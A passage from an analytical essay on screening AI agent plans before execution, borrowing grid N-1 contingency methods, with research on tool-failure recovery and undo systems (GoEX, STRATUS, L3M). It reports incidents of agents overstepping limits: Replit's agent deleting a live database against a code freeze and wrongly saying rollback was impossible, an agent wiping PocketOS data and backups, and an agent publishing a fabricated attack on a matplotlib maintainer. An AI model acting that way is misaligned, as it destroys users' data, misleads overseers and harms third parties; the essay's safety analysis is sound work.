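The middle scenario resembles an N-1 test applied to tools, since one tool is lost and the others have to be enough. Calls to working tools also succeeded normally only 60% of the time, with at most five random failures per task. Six of the nine failure types produced a visible problem, such as a timeout or a rejected login. The other three silently returned incomplete, outdated or false data.

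Chen and colleagues ran seven models on ten sets of tasks. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. In the other combination, it improved slightly, but that set had only 50 tasks and the improvement could be due to chance. Larger models held up only somewhat better. The largest Qwen model tested fell from 57.9% to 42.1% on one set of retail tasks.

The researchers also tried to improve recovery in a small model, Qwen3-4B. One method gave the model notes listing alternative tools, rules for when to retry, switch or stop, and estimates of how often tasks had recovered from each kind of error. The other trained the model on tasks with failing tools. The table shows the share of 402 unseen retail tasks that each version completed.

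| Version | No failures (%) | Failures, original tools (%) | Failures, with extra alternative tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| With recovery notes | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| With training | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| With both | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

The four versions would have scored practically the same on a test without failures. With failures and the original tools, the best version completed twice as many tasks as the worst. This is good evidence that performance without failures does little to predict performance after one.

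In a separate comparison with the notes held fixed, the list of alternatives and the rules raised the completion rate by 10.5 points, while the estimates alone raised it by 1.7. Working out alternatives in advance seems to help agents much as prepared remedies help grid operators. The notes lowered the completion rate from 33.8% to 29.2% when agents faced false data.

These tests use a deliberately extreme failure rate. The original model completed 53.2% of tasks when 95% of calls worked normally, but 21.6% in the matching run at the 60% setting. Chen and colleagues also simulated the failures instead of taking them from real incidents.

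The test omits two failures that matter greatly for files. When a failure is visible, the tool does nothing and the agent receives an error, and when it is silent, the tool carries out the action but returns wrong data. The test therefore never includes a tool that reports success after doing nothing, which may be what happened with Gemini's command to create the folder. It also never includes a timeout after an action that worked, so retrying after a timeout is always safe in the test, although in practice the retry can cause the damage.

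The test also gives no credit for stopping when every route is blocked. Chen and colleagues used that scenario in training but did not score it, because the existing tests reward only completed tasks. Gemini should have stopped when it could not create the folder.

### How an agent reacts to a false answer

A smaller experiment helps explain why a false report can be worse than an error. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) took 53 retail tasks and replayed the correct actions up to an order lookup. They changed the answer to that one call and calculated how likely the model, Qwen3-8B, was to take each of 17 possible next actions. They then continued the correct sequence and repeated the measurement after later calls.

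They replaced the answer with an error message, gave the order a false but valid status, or swapped in a payment method that did not belong to the customer. The error message changed the model's most likely next action in 28 cases, and in 16 of these the new action was to read the data again. The false status changed it in 15 cases, never to a check and in nine cases to an action that alters data, such as modifying an order. The wrong payment method never changed the most likely action.

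So this model tended to look again after a visible error but to act on a false answer. The same tendency would explain why Gemini kept moving files after a step it treated as successful. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers one small model, one kind of task, and few cases, some of which came from the same task.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model's own probabilities could reveal a bad answer, by measuring how unlikely the text was given the conversation so far. The error message stood out clearly. The wrong payment method also stood out in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct one had already appeared in the conversation. The false order status, the change most likely to trigger a harmful action, gave no consistent signal. These probabilities are therefore a poor substitute for checking the real state separately.

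### Recovery and screening

Both experiments measure how an agent responds after something goes wrong, whereas a pre-execution check measures whether the plan does damage if nobody responds. The batch script that moves three files runs without returning control to the agent between commands, so even an agent that always investigates errors could not do so until two files were gone. But a careless agent can safely run a script that confirms the folder exists before moving anything.

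A good recovery score also depends on the data surviving the failure. Chen and colleagues' agents can retry a failed lookup because the order is still in the database. Retrying does not restore overwritten files, and Vanlightly points out that an agent with a false picture of the system may make the damage worse when it tries to repair it.

The experiments are still useful for designing a check. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the contingency list should include false reports, because the agent may not investigate them. Chen and colleagues' scenarios suggest that the check should treat some failures as lasting, so that a plan cannot pass just by retrying the same command.

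An agent recovering from a failure can also depart from the plan that passed the check. When Gemini found subfolders left behind, it improvised commands to move them, and when Gupta asked for his files back, it improvised again. A check of the original plan doesn't cover those commands. The software that releases commands should treat every departure from the plan as a new plan and screen it starting from the current state of the files.

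## Deleted data and published messages when no component fails

Gemini apparently lost a user's files because one command had no effect, but an agent can do just as much damage when every command works as written. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and in February 2026 another agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer. An N-1 check of the deletion would have found nothing beyond what a nominal-case check would find, and there was no agreed way to calculate the harm from the attack.

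### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs code on request. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his complaint that the agent deleted a database even though he had told it not to change code without permission. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and the project was under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software.

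Lemkin also wrote on SaaStr that the test and live versions of his application shared one database, and that the agent ran the destructive commands after its queries came back empty. The agent then told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked, according to a post of his reproduced by LatestLY. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

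The step-failure check would have approved this plan, although it would have caught the unsafe file moves. It flags only losses beyond K(0), the contents lost when every step works, and here K(0) already included the deleted records. Leaving out the deletion would have saved them.

The same reasoning applies to any component. Let H(0) be the harm when everything works and H(c) the harm after the loss of component c. An N-1 check can catch something that a nominal-case check misses only if

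H(c) > H(0) for at least one c on the contingency list.

The agent's plan in the city example met this condition, but the deletion did not, because a dropped connection or a rejected password would have prevented the harm.

Let D be the set of contents that the plan is allowed to destroy. The check should release the plan only if D includes everything in K(0), the contents destroyed in the nominal run. During a freeze D is empty, so one simulated run is enough to reject any plan that destroys data. The operator could also skip the simulation and withdraw the agent's permission to write to the database. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the database enforced it.

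The empty query results could themselves count as a failure. If a fault produced them, a contingency list that included "the query result is wrong" would have exposed the danger. A checker that ran the deletion on a copy of the real database would have counted the lost records without this entry, so the entry helps only if the checker has to rely on the agent's description of the data.

A database easily meets the first of the criterion's four presuppositions, because software can predict the exact effect of a deletion by running it on a copy. The limit is a list of permitted deletions rather than a number, and the owner can list the databases, backups and passwords involved. Whether failures happen one at a time matters only for recovery. The N-1 calculation is therefore possible for a plan like this one, but it is useful only for checking whether the data could be restored.

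Masad's first remedy was to separate test databases from live ones. By 2026, Replit's documentation described an agent that reads live data through a read-only copy. This prevents the same accident without anyone having to predict what the agent will do.

### Data and backups lost in one call

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the company's test environment. The AI Incident Database records that the agent deleted a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, using an access token with broad permissions. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call removed both the live database and its volume-level backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database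 (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same volume as the data and that Railway's interface required no confirmation.

Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and Crane announced this on 27 April. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours.

Grid planners treat everything that one fault disconnects as a single contingency. A check on an agent's plan should likewise group data with any backups that the same command would delete. Deleting PocketOS's database also deleted its backups, so listing them as separate components would have wrongly counted the backups as a surviving copy. The table shows what remains after a command deletes the live data.

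| Backups before the command | Backups left afterwards | Backups left if one of these is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same volume as the data | 0 | 0 | Fails both checks |
| One, stored separately | 1 | 0 | Passes the nominal case, fails N-1 |
| Two, each stored separately | 2 | 1 | Passes both checks |

An accurate nominal simulation would have rejected the PocketOS command, because the command left no backup that the company could restore without outside help. An N-1 check adds protection when there is only one separate backup. It would treat that backup as missing and block the deletion until someone had made a second copy. This matters because backups can be incomplete, out of date or unreadable, and owners often find this out only when they need them.

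Two backups count as independent only if no single command or password can destroy both. The checker also needs evidence that each backup works, preferably from a recent trial restore. It shouldn't ask the agent, since Replit's agent was wrong about its own rollback.

A deletion that passes this test can be recovered from, but it may still be prohibited. The Replit command would have violated the freeze even with two good backups. Other deletions should leave no copy, such as when a customer has a legal right to have personal data erased. These deletions fail the test, so the check needs an approved exception for them.

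Like an emergency rating, Railway's 48-hour delay helps only if people notice the problem in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, and the company noticed quickly. But if an agent deletes something less visible at 17:00 on a Friday and staff don't discover it until 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours will have passed and the delay will have expired.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the library slightly faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human in the loop for new code and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the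 agent presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) describes the same sequence of events.

According to the agent's own log, published as *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, wrote the post, uploaded it and linked to it in a comment on the closed proposal. Two minor steps failed. The computer could not find one command until the agent gave its full location, and the first link was wrong, so the agent deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. A step-failure check could have found the bad link in advance, but fixing it would only have helped the agent spread the attack.

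It is unclear whether a person wanted the attack. The agent's anonymous operator later said they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. The answer affects who is to blame, but a pre-execution check would receive the same text and commands in each case.

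### Why reputation has no rating

A checker would have to predict a measurable state to screen the post as grid operators screen a switching plan, but there is no agreed measure of what people believe about Shambaugh. Someone could count page views, hostile comments or lost job offers, but these may change in different directions. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. This is some evidence that the post persuaded people, but commenters are not a representative sample of readers.

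The effect is also hard to predict because it depends on how readers respond. Outage factors on a grid don't depend on how much power is flowing, but readers' reactions changed with what they saw first. Shambaugh found that support for the agent generally appeared where people linked directly to its post, rather than to his account or the full discussion.

Some people who read a published message then publish about it themselves. The news site Ars Technica covered the dispute in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and then withdrew the article. Simulating the agent's four steps would not have predicted this.

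A publisher could test a draft on a thousand people and measure the average change in their opinions. This would work better for an advertisement than for an accusation, because the harm to the person accused may depend on a single employer or on one stranger who decides to harass them, and the average gives little information about either.

Even a perfect prediction would need a limit to compare it with. If a model correctly predicted that 25% of readers would think less of Shambaugh, nobody could say whether the limit should be 5% or 50%. A power line's rating applies whatever the reason for the current, but whether damage to a reputation is acceptable depends on the reason for it. An accurate report of fraud can justifiably ruin someone's reputation, while a false accusation is wrong even if it convinces only one reader. A numerical cap could block the report and allow the accusation.

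The contingency list doesn't help either. The operator could list the blog's server, the agent's account and the link, but losing any of them would have made the attack harder to find, so the nominal case, with no failures, is again the worst. The operator can't list readers as components, because nobody knows in advance who they will be and a reader who ignores the post has not failed.

The last assumption, that failures mostly happen one at a time, depends on restoring the normal state between them, and there is no comparable way to restore it after a message is published. The post stayed online after the agent apologised, and removing it would not have removed copies or changed readers' minds. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would remain.

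A correction can also mislead people. Shambaugh reports that some readers took the withdrawal of the Ars Technica article as a sign that the underlying story was wrong. He spent hours writing his own reply on the day of the attack and believes it worked, at least for now. The reply gave readers more information, which is different from returning them to what they believed before.

### Parts of a plan that can still be screened

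The strongest argument for using the criterion here is that plans to send messages or money contain many steps with measurable effects. Suppose an agent looks up a supplier's account number and pays €5,000. The supplier gets the money in the nominal case, but a stranger gets it if the lookup returns the wrong account. If the limit on money sent to the wrong person is €100, the plan passes the nominal case and fails the N-1 check.

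The agent could instead send €1, wait for the supplier to confirm receipt through a separate channel, and then send the other €4,999. If the lookup is wrong, only €1 is lost. Losing more would require both a wrong lookup and a false confirmation, and the N-1 criterion covers only single failures. The confirmation must not rely on the same records as the lookup, because one error in them could then defeat both steps.

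The same method works for confidential email. The checker can assume that the address lookup is wrong and test whether a salary list would reach someone outside the company, even though it can't calculate what the recipients will think. The limit in this test is the set of people permitted to read the list.

A reviewer can also apply the idea to the claims in a text, by assuming that each one in turn is false and asking who would be hurt. If the agent was wrong about Shambaugh's motives, its post accused a named volunteer of prejudice without grounds. That is a good reason to hold the post, and the reviewer does not have to measure reputation to see it. But it is a judgement, and two reviewers could disagree. Several claims may also be false at once. Much of the attack depended on one belief about why Shambaugh had closed the proposal, so assuming that only one accusation was false would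 have left the others in place.

For posts about named people, a fixed rule that a person must read the text before the agent publishes it seems more reliable than a calculation. The rule would delay harmless messages, including thank-you notes, but reading one usually takes only a few minutes. It also requires an operator who is willing to read them. MJ Rathbun's operator said that when the agent reported other people's comments, the usual reply was "you respond, dont ask me".

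### Undo and limits on damage

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a version of grid operators' corrective security for use with language-model agents. Their software runs the agent's action and then lets a person judge the result, because results are often easier to judge than code. It relies on an undo function and on limits set in advance on what the agent can reach.

GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change. In reversal, a language model writes a command that should cancel the original one, and the software tries both on a small test database. Other people can keep using the database, but this method depends on the model writing the right command. In versioning, the software holds the change in an open transaction until the user accepts it or restores the earlier state. This method relies on the database's own guarantees, but it slows the system down, and other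 users may have to wait.

GoEX gives the model the original command and the database's schema, which describes the tables and columns but not the records in them, so the model can't write a command that restores 1,200 deleted records. Unless someone had saved the records first, only versioning would have undone the Replit deletion.

For calls to outside services, GoEX keeps a table of actions and their reversals. When an action isn't in the table, the model generates a reversal, and the software records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new action. One mistake is tolerable when the action creates a calendar entry, but not when it deletes a company's only database. Developers who need a guarantee can restrict the agent to actions they have already confirmed are reversible.

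Some actions cannot be undone, and Patil and colleagues give sending an email as an example. For these, GoEX limits the damage by looking for the name of a service in the user's request and giving the agent only the passwords for that service. A request to send a Slack message would not give the agent access to the user's bank. This would probably not have protected PocketOS, because the same Railway token reached both the test and live environments. The limit has to apply to individual databases and actions, not just to whole services.

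The paper reports no measurements of how often the undo function works, so it supports the design mainly by argument.

### STRATUS and repairs that make matters worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested undo on a more specific job, repairing faults in cloud services. STRATUS uses separate agents to detect a fault, diagnose it, repair it and undo failed repairs. It measures the state s of the service with a severity score:

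μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinity. STRATUS records the state before a repair, and the repair agent then runs a plan of up to 20 commands. If the score afterwards is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent.

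In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty software version raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change and the score returns to 15. Chen and colleagues prove that the score between plans never exceeds its initial value, assuming that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly.

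To make the second assumption hold, STRATUS rejects commands that it cannot reverse or converts them into ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This pre-execution check is the part of STRATUS that would matter most for the Replit deletion. The severity score could have stayed the same after that deletion, because an application can run on an empty database without triggering alerts.

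With OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in one set of tests, compared with six for the next best agent. Chen and colleagues also tested it without its main safeguards:

| Version | Problems solved, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 |

Retrying helped little when each attempt started with the damage left by the last one. The sample is small, but a difference of six problems is large enough to be good evidence that undo helps agents finish repairs. The result does not show how often undo would fail on a real service.

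On a second set, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems. This result is less convincing because in eight problems the agent benefited from a test setup that let it remove the fault by restarting part of the service. Chen and colleagues note that this may not work for real faults that persist after a restart. GPT-4o is an old model, so current ones may need fewer attempts. Evidence from working services is still scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, found that support for practices of this kind came mainly from code repositories and test systems.

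The proof covers the score between plans but not while a plan is running. While the faulty version was running, the score reached 30, and customers could have experienced that outage even though STRATUS later reversed it. Each plan is limited to 20 commands, but one command can cause a complete crash.

STRATUS also does not test what the next failure would do. If a repair reduces a service from three healthy machines to one, and no alert covers the loss of spare machines, the score may not rise, in which case STRATUS keeps the change. An N-1 check would reject it because losing the remaining machine would stop the service. A cloud operator could use both undo and N-1 screening, since they address different dangers.

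Undoing a change depends on noticing the harm in time. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a controller that saves the state of a group of servers before a change, watches the service for some seconds and reverses the change if performance falls. This is quick enough for many faults but could miss a delayed crash like the one at Azure Front Door.

### What undo leaves behind

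Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exactly undoing an action is difficult when it affects an application's own data or anything outside the cloud system. The table shows what a successful reversal would restore in several cases.

| Action | What undo can restore | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting records that have a separate backup | The records as they were at the last backup | Missing later entries, and business lost during the outage |
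| Making a cloud fault worse | The earlier configuration | Customer requests that failed in the meantime |
| Paying the wrong person | The money, if the recipient or bank returns it | The whole loss, if neither does |
| Sending a confidential message | The conversation as it looked before | Copies, and what the recipients now know |
| Publishing an accusation | The website as it looked before | Copies, later articles and changed opinions |

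Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, build this distinction into software developed at Amazon. Their agents may act without asking if the software can undo the action or if a permission already limits what the action can affect. Other actions go to a reviewer, and then to a person if the agent and reviewer can't find a safer way to do the work. Rewinding an agent restores the files it changed, but Eisenach and colleagues state that it cannot recall anything that has already left the computer.

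Limiting an action's reach works well for deletions, because a token that covers only a test database can't destroy the live one. It works less well for published text. An agent allowed to upload files only to its own blog has a narrow reach by this definition, so such a system could let it publish without review. MJ Rathbun published its attack by uploading a file to its own blog.
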